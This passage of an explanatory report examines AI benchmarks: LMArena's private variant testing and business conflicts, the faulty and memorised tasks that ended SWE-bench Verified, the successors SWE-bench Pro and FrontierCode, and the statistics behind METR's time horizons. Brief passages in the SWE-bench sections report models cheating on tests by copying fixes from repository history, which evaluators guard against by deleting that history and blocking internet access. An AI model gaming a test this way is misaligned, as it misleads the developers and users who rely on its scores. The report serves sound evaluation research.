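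Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice is older. An experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November 2024. OpenAI overtook it on 20 November, and Google regained the lead the next day with another version. A large model takes more than a week to develop, so Google probably had more than one candidate ready. The dates don't show how many it had tested on the site, or whether it held the second one back on purpose.

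In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied favouring any provider. The company said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues count four unreleased Cohere models on the main leaderboard, all submitted for their study.

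Yet in the same reply LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every provider may test several variants. Cohere says it learned of the practice in November 2024, and only because it asked. There is therefore good evidence that labs made very unequal use of private testing, and smaller labs may not have known that they could do the same. The evidence that LMArena meant to favour the big labs is much weaker.

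LMArena also wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models. But a few weeks earlier, it had published a score for a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the released one.

### How much the best of 27 gains by luck

Suppose a lab enters 27 identical copies of one model. Different visitors judge each copy, so the scores differ by chance. If a copy receives n votes against evenly matched opponents whose own scores are well known, the standard error of its score is about

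(400 / ln 10) × (2 / √n) ≈ 347 / √n points

With 1,000 votes per copy, the standard deviation of a copy's score is 11 points. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the lab can expect the highest-scoring of 27 copies to score about 22 points above its true level. That corresponds to a predicted win rate of 53% against an equally good model. With 3,000 votes per copy, the expected gain falls to about 13 points.

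Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other developers' models could fit between them on the leaderboard. LMArena replied that the difference is statistical noise, because the two confidence intervals, each about 20 points either way, overlap. That is correct, but a lab that can submit many variants and keep the best is selecting for this noise.

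The main disagreement is over how large the gain is. From their simulation, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one summary in their paper, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. LMArena found a gain of about 11 points in its own simulation of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The formula above gives 14 points for that case, so LMArena's figure is about right if the gain comes only from luck.

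Noise of 6 to 11 points can't produce gains of 50 or 100. To gain 50 points by picking the best of 20 variants, a lab needs scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, so most of the variation must come from real differences between the variants. LMArena makes this objection in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. It argues that the simulation confuses getting a lucky score with choosing a better model, and that helping labs choose a better model "is part of a benchmark's job!"

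Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement noise has one of 10. Observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22 points, and the winner will score about 45 points above the average variant. Of that lead, 20² / (20² + 10²), or four fifths, is real, so the winner is truly about 36 points better and about 9 points are luck. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so some of it is probably real.

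The evidence therefore supports the claim that private testing biases scores upwards, but not the claim that it adds 100 points through luck. LMArena's defence is also limited, because "better" here means that Arena's visitors prefer the model. A lab that picks its variant by their votes may end up with one that pleases them without being more capable. Meta's experimental Maverick, customised for human preference, came from that kind of optimisation.

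LMArena argues that new votes soon erase any gain from luck. A variant that gained 22 points by luck over 1,000 test votes would keep only about 7 of them after 2,000 new votes. But most people read the ranking on launch day. Under the rules at the time, LMArena could announce a model's score once it had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing, so the first published score could include all of the lucky votes.

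Willison was also disappointed by the reply because, he wrote, the site encourages labs to game it if they can submit dozens of models and publish only the best score. He added that the hidden scores would have helped outsiders judge how well those labs were doing. LMArena's answer was that it publishes the score of whichever model the lab releases, but a lab that releases its top scorer fully complies with that rule.

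### Who gets the votes, and what they are worth in training

Private testing also gives labs data on what Arena's visitors ask, because a company can keep any request that Arena sends to a model on the company's servers. Using each provider's share of battles, Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data, Google received 19.2%, all 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models, whose makers also publish more about how they built them, received 8.9%.

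LMArena objected that open models had a share of 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The two sides were mostly counting different things, since the paper's two categories of open model add up to 38.6%. The concentration in a few companies is real on either count, but two companies can receive the same request because each battle involves two models.

Part of the imbalance comes from how often Arena shows each model. On some days in early 2025, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use, and that the largest labs often have several of them. This is a reasonable way to run a website, but it also means that labs already near the top learn the most about what voters want.

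To find out whether the data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of the training mixture came from Arena battles. They tested the models on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users. On ArenaHard, GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
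|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, which is the 112% relative gain in the paper's abstract. The same change among human voters on Arena would raise a model's score by about 200 points. But no humans voted, and LMArena rightly objects that ArenaHard is not the Arena. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings. By Goodhart's law, that correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena data.

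The experiment does show that a modest amount of training on such data can greatly improve results on similar requests. The flat MMLU scores suggest that the improvement was narrow but don't prove it, because a model may have learned to answer open-ended questions more helpfully, which multiple-choice questions wouldn't measure.

Some of the prompts are also predictable. Of those Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% turned up again word for word. A lab with last month's prompts can evidently study some of next month's, although Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, an analyst's profile of the company, describes the live prompts as something labs can't study in advance. Outsiders don't know how many labs train on this data, but Singh and colleagues think it likely that labs do, because a high rank is valuable.

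Their last criticism concerns models that drop out. They found that Arena had all but stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though its code listed only 47 as retired. The Bradley-Terry model used to rank them assumes that the contests stay the same. But models that drop out are judged only on older requests, and the share of requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of all four. The researchers chose the simulation's win rates, so it shows that the problem can occur but gives little indication of how much it distorted the actual leaderboard. Open models were only somewhat more likely to drop out than proprietary ones, at 88–89% against 80%.

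### Arena's rules since the audit

LMArena accepted some of the criticism. It began a public list of retired models in June 2025. It also promised that if a lab had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after the release.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, has a broader rule. It treats any score that includes votes from before a model's release as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive, however many variants the lab tested. This addresses most of the problem of lucky scores, provided that people who quote a score also say it is preliminary. The policy also has a rule that would have covered a case like Maverick's. A company that launches a model on Arena shortly before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions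 are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

Arena has not adopted the audit's main proposals, which were to publish the score of every variant and to limit how many variants a provider can test at once, for example to three. Labs may still test several variants and receive the results privately. At least 20% of battles must be between two public models, but the rest can include an unreleased one.

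LMArena's rules on sharing data have become weaker. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which it has since replaced, the company promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. It now promises to share "a fraction of the data".

Arena now logs changes to its method, and the log shows how much the scores depend on that method. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. When Arena began counting these votes in May, it added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry calculation to keep the biases out of the scores.

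### What Arena sells to the labs it ranks

Arena earned nothing for more than two years. It became a company in April 2025, the month of the Llama 4 episode and the audit, and raised $100 million in May at a $600 million valuation, according to Sacra. In the announcement, LMArena promised to "always be a neutral, open, community-driven space".

Its first paid product, AI Evaluations, followed in September 2025. It gives labs and other businesses a detailed analysis of how their models perform with Arena's users. Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* names OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers. That round raised $150 million in January 2026. By June annualised revenue had reached $100 million, more than three times December's figure, though The Next Web points out that customers pay for what they use, so the revenue isn't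 guaranteed to recur. In October Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its valuation had grown fivefold in seventeen months, so the events of April 2025 evidently did not deter investors.

Arena's business gives it a conflict of interest. According to Sacra, its revenue rises with the number of battles, votes and prompts a customer runs through the platform. The cap on private variants that the audit recommended for fairness could therefore cost Arena money. No source contains evidence that a paying lab has received a better rank, and the score still comes from visitors who don't know which models they are judging.

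The product may affect the ranking in a less direct way. LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* (2026) says that labs need "actionable feedback on how to improve their models" and reports huge demand for fresh, expert-level data. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive, told TechCrunch that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as companies such as Scale AI, which supply human judgements for refining models. A lab can pay Arena to learn what its voters like, adjust a model accordingly, and then advertise the model's rank with the same voters. The lab may well end up with a better model, but a rise in its Arena score is weaker evidence of greater ability than the same rise would be for a lab that had never seen the data.

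## SWE-bench Verified, from standard coding test to withdrawal

Code is easier to check than conversation because running it shows whether it works. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real repairs to Python software, relies on this kind of check. OpenAI helped create it in August 2024, and its scores soon became standard in launch announcements for new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after finding that many of the tasks were faulty and that models had been trained on some of them.

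### How a SWE-bench task works

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original *SWE-bench* from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each project has a repository, which holds its code and the history of changes. Users report bugs or request features in messages called issues. A programmer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review before merging it into the code. Many pull requests also add tests, short programs that check whether the code behaves as intended.

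The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. It kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. It then ran the new tests before and after each fix and kept only the pull requests where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, which averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. It must edit the code without seeing the tests. To pass, the edited code must pass the tests that failed before the human repair and passed after it, without breaking those that already worked. The score is the percentage of tasks passed, with no partial credit. The human repairs are mostly small, averaging 33 changed lines, but early models had trouble finding the right lines. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude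 2, passed 1.96% of tasks.

### The choice of the 500 tasks

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, but a test that underestimated models would have given poor warning of them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a nearly impossible task based on a report that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording that the developers had settled on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

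To remove flawed tasks, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI dropped it if even one of them found a severe problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. To reach 500, OpenAI kept as many of the tasks expected to take the longest as it could and chose the rest at random. The developers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 tasks and more than an hour for only 45.

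GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the full benchmark to 33.2% on the new subset. Part of the rise came from the subset's larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks.

Jimenez and colleagues had designed SWE-bench so that anyone could keep adding issues created after a model was trained. The reviewed set was much harder to refresh because people had checked its 500 tasks by hand. Its questions and answers were also already public, and OpenAI warned in the launch post that large models trained on internet text were likely to have seen them.

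### Rising scores under different conditions

Scores rose quickly for two years and then slowed:

| Date | Score | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1.96% (Claude 2) | SWE-bench, full set |
| August 2024 | 20% (top of the leaderboard) | SWE-bench, full set |
| August 2024 | 33.2% (GPT-4o) | SWE-bench Verified |
| Early 2025 | 40–52% (leading models) | SWE-bench Verified |
| August 2025 | 74.9% (GPT-5) | SWE-bench Verified |
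| February 2026 | 80.9% (best score to date) | SWE-bench Verified |

These figures come from different test conditions. The most important difference is the scaffold, the software around the model, which accounts for some of the rise in the table. On Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly in February 2026 when Epoch upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits.

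Systems also differ in how many attempts they make. The Verified leaderboard on the SWE-bench website includes systems that run a simple loop alongside others that produce several solutions and review them before submitting one. The default view now shows every model running in the same basic environment, which makes the models comparable but may understate what a lab's own product can do.

Labs also left out tasks that wouldn't run reliably on their computers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, though later Anthropic releases used all 500. GPT-5 scored 74.9%, or about 357 of the 477 tasks. Had OpenAI included the other 23, the score could have been anywhere from 71.4% to 76.0%. That range is 4.6 points wide, and the record rose by six points over the next six months. The real effect was probably much smaller. Epoch leaves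 out 16 tasks itself, and calculates that doing so would change GPT-5 Mini's published score by only 0.1 points.

Another difference is that Epoch tries to prevent cheating by deleting the repository history that follows the issue and blocking internet access. The later history can include the human fix, so a model that searches it could otherwise find the answer.

### OpenAI's audit

By early 2026, an obvious possible explanation for the slowdown was that the remaining tasks were faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, describes an audit of the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and a second team checked any fault they reported.

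OpenAI found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the issue didn't mention. For one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that gave the function another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't describe. One such task came from a pull request that fixed three bugs, but the description given to the model covered only one. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

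The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3, so it does not mean that most of the benchmark was broken. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%, and the record of 80.9% was already within three points of that. Epoch had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems it had judged almost impossible, which account for 6.2 percentage points of the model's score. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue didn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, a framework for building websites, had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A human expert on Django might have remembered this too, but most people reading the benchmark scores would have taken a pass to mean that the model had worked out the fix.

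To look more widely for memorised answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5.2 produced the key change for one Django problem from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and fix from its ID number. GPT-5 had the answers while questioning the models, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't given them away. The examples show that all three models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each could recall.

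OpenAI had a commercial reason to retire the test, since Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But anyone can inspect the faulty tasks, and later studies by other groups also found extensive memorisation.

### How much of the score came from memory

A model that can recall a repair when asked may still be able to work it out without relying on memory. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested this by disguising the repositories. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. A Django component called `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points.

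Chen and colleagues also disguised tasks newer than the models, to check whether disguised code is just harder to work with. Scores on those tasks held steady, although the models needed more steps. This is good evidence that scores on Verified fell because the disguise removed familiar cues. However, three of the four models were small, cheap versions, and the largest models may depend on memory to a different degree.

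*BenchChecker* (2026) instead removes the tasks it classes as contaminated. The scores of the ten leading entries fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms, or about nine points for a score of 75%. They fell by more than 20% on tasks of one to four hours and by less than 10% on shorter ones. Memorization seems to have helped most on the hard tasks, the ones that still separated the best models.

Scores rose almost 48 points, from GPT-4o's 33.2% to the later record of 80.9%. If memorization added roughly 6 to 14 points, it could easily account for the last six points of that rise but not for most of it, especially as the 2024 models had probably been trained on the same repositories.

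### Would maintainers merge the code?

The tests can also be too lenient, because code may work and still be unfit to keep. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the 12 projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The five models dated from mid-2024 to September 2025.

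Maintainers are inconsistent reviewers, so METR also showed them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They approved only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, and approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below test scores.

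Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug, errors the hidden tests had missed. Most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reported that maintainers would "never" merge these solutions. That goes further than METR, which points out that human programmers normally revise their work after a review, while the models had one attempt. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the standard, and it expects better instructions would fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they usually rely on.

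METR's results and OpenAI's audit need not conflict, because the tests can be too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues and would accept a patch for only one of them. OpenAI deliberately chose problems that were hard for o3, and its engineers asked whether a solution worked, which is a lower bar than whether a maintainer would merge it.

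### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. It was made by Scale AI, the data-labelling company in which Meta had bought its large stake. OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers on Pro than on Verified. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a public set of 731 tasks in four programming languages.

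The recommendation lasted less than five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a human counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate panel of engineers counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July without naming a replacement, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

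The record score is itself suspicious. In their review, the agents attributed about 30 of the 200 broken tasks to overly lenient tests. The other 170 or so had hidden requirements, overly strict tests or misleading descriptions. A model that failed all of these could score at most about 77%, so the best model must have passed some of them by a good guess, from memory or by cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro in June because some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' histories.

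Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its coding index with DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve. After the change, OpenAI's coding tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points in the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests, so OpenAI again stood to gain from a test's removal. But its complaint about SWE-bench Pro has independent support. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a check of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

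### FrontierCode and the companies behind the new tests

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode in June 2026 to measure what METR had found missing. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. They divided the requirements into those that would block a merge and those that only affect quality. A solution that misses any blocking requirement scores zero, while other solutions earn a weighted share of the points.

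Ordinary tests check whether the code works. FrontierCode also runs the model's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail, and uses a language model to judge style. Another model can adapt the tests to fit a solution, so that a good one isn't rejected over the name of a function.

One task asks for a new function that prints every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The output is identical, but a later change to the function could split the message, so the maintainer made this a blocking fault. Programmers may disagree about whether the maintainer's decision is good judgement or an unstated requirement like those OpenAI criticised in Verified.

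Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, draws on 55% more repositories and has 43% more blocking requirements. Every model that Cognition lists scored lower than on the previous version:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
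| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Cognition competes with some of the companies whose models it grades and buys from others. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a customer profile, features Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research and one of FrontierCode's creators, who tests Claude models inside Devin. Cognition's own SWE-2 fell from third to sixth place among the eight models in the new version, which is some evidence that the company didn't design the test to favor itself. But Cognition planned to keep the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't audit them as OpenAI audited Verified. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page carries the label "Not enough info".

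Other new tests have similar limits. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code licensed from companies, which models can't have memorised. Its top score, 38.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, comes from repeated runs on only ten tasks. A few different tasks could have changed the score considerably.

### Whether training for the test also taught coding

Much of the training that raises a model's SWE-bench score also gives it practice at programming. Jimenez and colleagues released the original benchmark with 19,000 training examples from other repositories. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) added 4,723 tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. A lab that trains a model on thousands of repairs outside the test is teaching it work that is useful in itself, unlike the Texarkana contractors, who taught the answers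 to a particular test.

There is fairly strong evidence that models gained real skill. METR's maintainers approved many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which model had written them. Approval may have risen about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers that estimate weak because it shrinks when only the leading models are counted. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. This claim comes from the vendor, but it concerns far larger jobs than the repairs in SWE-bench.

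OpenAI's verdict is compatible with this. OpenAI says that Verified gave a strong signal of progress after its release, and only that later improvements stopped reflecting real ability. It is harder to establish how much the benchmark contributed to that progress. Labs had a commercial reason to build better coding models with or without a leaderboard, and the training sets show only that researchers built training tasks in the benchmark's format.

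Models with good scores also still fall short of what employers expect of their staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work in November, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

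## METR's time-horizon chart and how it is calculated

A benchmark percentage doesn't show how large a job a model can do. GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, for example, doesn't show that few of the benchmark's software repairs would take an engineer more than an hour. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed measuring ability in human working time instead. Its main metric, the 50% time horizon, is the time people typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

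METR plots the time horizons of leading models against their release dates. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means exponential growth. The points fall close to a straight line, and in the original paper the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019. The chart became one of the most widely shared pictures in AI.

### Tasks, human timings and model runs

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six were single steps that might take a programmer one to 30 seconds. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems that take people between about a minute and 30 hours. The last seven were AI research problems that take at least eight hours each. One family of easy tasks involves finding a simple fact on Wikipedia, while harder tasks include training a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories.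 A scoring program marks every result as a success or a failure.

In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced this suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. It contains 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, compared with 14 before.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) says that people and models get the same instructions, submit answers in the same way and are scored by the same program. METR typically collects about four human attempts per task, drops the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes. METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that have no valid human timing, often because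 too few people succeeded.

Each model then attempts each task several times without help. METR records only whether it succeeded, not how long it took. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a model either passed every run of a task or failed every run, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. The repeated runs therefore add less information than independent runs would, and a model's horizon depends mainly on how many different tasks the suite has near the model's limit.

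### The fitted curve

METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as the logarithm of human time rises. For a task that takes people a time t, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other parameter, β, sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For each model, a program finds the h and β that make the recorded successes and failures most probable. Tasks in the same family resemble one another, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight.

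The horizon at any other success rate p comes from solving the same equation for t. METR (2026) gives the result in a research note on its modelling assumptions:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. The note also reports that until March 2026, METR's code mistakenly added a penalty to the fit, so it did not find the most probable values of h and β.

METR estimates uncertainty by resampling its data thousands of times. Each time, it randomly draws task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve. The 95% confidence interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting time horizons.

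METR fits each model's logistic curve without using the model's release date, so the curve can't produce the exponential trend by itself, though some critics suspect it does. METR uses the curve only to find the task length at which a model goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing, and using other curves to find this point gives much the same trend.

### Claude Opus 4.5 as an example

For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two numbers determine the whole curve. Setting 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β) gives

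β = ln 4 / ln(289 / 27) ≈ 0.585

Each doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of success by 2^(−0.585), or about two thirds. On one-hour tasks the odds are about 2.5 to 1, a 71% success rate. An eight-hour task is three doublings longer, so the odds fall to 2.5 × (2/3)³, or about 0.74 to 1, a 43% success rate.

The 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. This table shows the success rates that the curve implies for METR's estimate and for each end of the interval, with β held at 0.585:

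| Human time for the task | Horizon of 1 h 49 min | Horizon of 4 h 49 min | Horizon of 20 h 25 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 76% | 85% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 59% | 71% | 85% |
| 4 hours | 39% | 53% | 72% |
| 8 hours | 30% | 43% | 63% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 33% | 54% |

The curve is quite flat, so Opus 4.5 should still fail about one in seven tasks that take a person 15 minutes, and solve a third of those that take two working days. "A model that can work for five hours" is therefore a poor description of it, because its success rate doesn't drop suddenly at five hours, and because the five hours refer to how long the tasks take a person.

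The 80% figure is less reliable than the 50% figure. The fitted curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom can't move separately. Suppose a new model had twice Opus 4.5's 50% horizon because it solved more of the very long tasks, and its β fell to 0.45. Its 80% horizon would still be about 27 minutes, even if it had also become somewhat better at short tasks. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, refitted the data with a different statistical model and concluded that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. For 99% success, the formula gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of seven seconds, a sign that the formula is unreliable that far from the data.

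### The limits that Thomas Kwa describes

Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's lead authors, listed its limitations on the METR blog in January 2026. He wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. He had "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, so it makes little sense to care whether a new model beats the previous record by 10% or 20%.

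The horizon is the amount of human labour that a model can replace at a 50% success rate. It is often misread as the length of time a model can work on its own, but models usually finish much faster than people. A five-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an employer can hand over every task shorter than five hours, because some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, especially if mistakes are costly and hard to notice.

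Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. When METR applied the method to other kinds of tasks, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. In some areas, the time a task takes a human may not predict a model's success at all. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success rate and a job's price, which should roughly reflect how long the job takes. Kwa doesn't know why the two are uncorrelated.

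Even within software, METR's tasks are better defined and more self-contained than most jobs, and they need little knowledge of a particular project. None involves working with another person, so it isn't clear whether a three-year horizon would mean that a model could finish a three-year project without a manager or only with regular feedback from one.

The suite was also running out of long tasks. Kwa noted that most of the longer ones have only estimated human completion times, so a systematic error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The shortage became worse with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for it, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. When a model solves most of the long tasks, too few failures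 remain to show where its success rate drops below half, so the upper end of the interval becomes very high.

Kwa stands by the rate of improvement, which he considers more important than any one model's horizon. Because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, even large errors in individual timings have little effect on the slope. The slope would be about the same, for example, whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

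### How good are the human timings?

Nathan Witkin makes the harshest critique in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the human timings are so poor that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the chart. The HCAST team recruited 140 engineers, mainly through METR staff's professional networks. The 2025 paper used 286 of their successful attempts on 97 tasks, or about three per task, and the same people often worked on several tasks. Witkin considers this sample far too small and unrepresentative to support claims about how long tasks take "humans".

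Witkin also objects that paying the engineers $50 to $100 an hour rewarded them for being slow. This objection is weaker, because the fastest person on each task received a bonus of their hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone spent on it. On a four-hour task with three participants, each had on average a one-in-three chance of four hours' extra pay. Working an hour longer would have earned one hour's pay and reduced that chance. Witkin calls the bonus uncertain and unlikely, but with so few competitors it was worth trying for.

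His best evidence is about expertise. On some real problems from METR's own software, the staff who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than hired engineers. In METR's recordings of 50 attempts, people also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit often took a quarter to three quarters of the time.

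If the same ratio applied to the whole suite, Opus 4.5's horizon of 289 minutes would shrink to between 16 and 58 minutes of work by someone who already knows the code. The 289-minute figure is relevant to a company that would otherwise hire an outside contractor, and the shorter range to one that would give the job to an experienced employee. Headlines that give the horizon as "five hours" will mislead many readers if they omit that this is the time for someone unfamiliar with the code.

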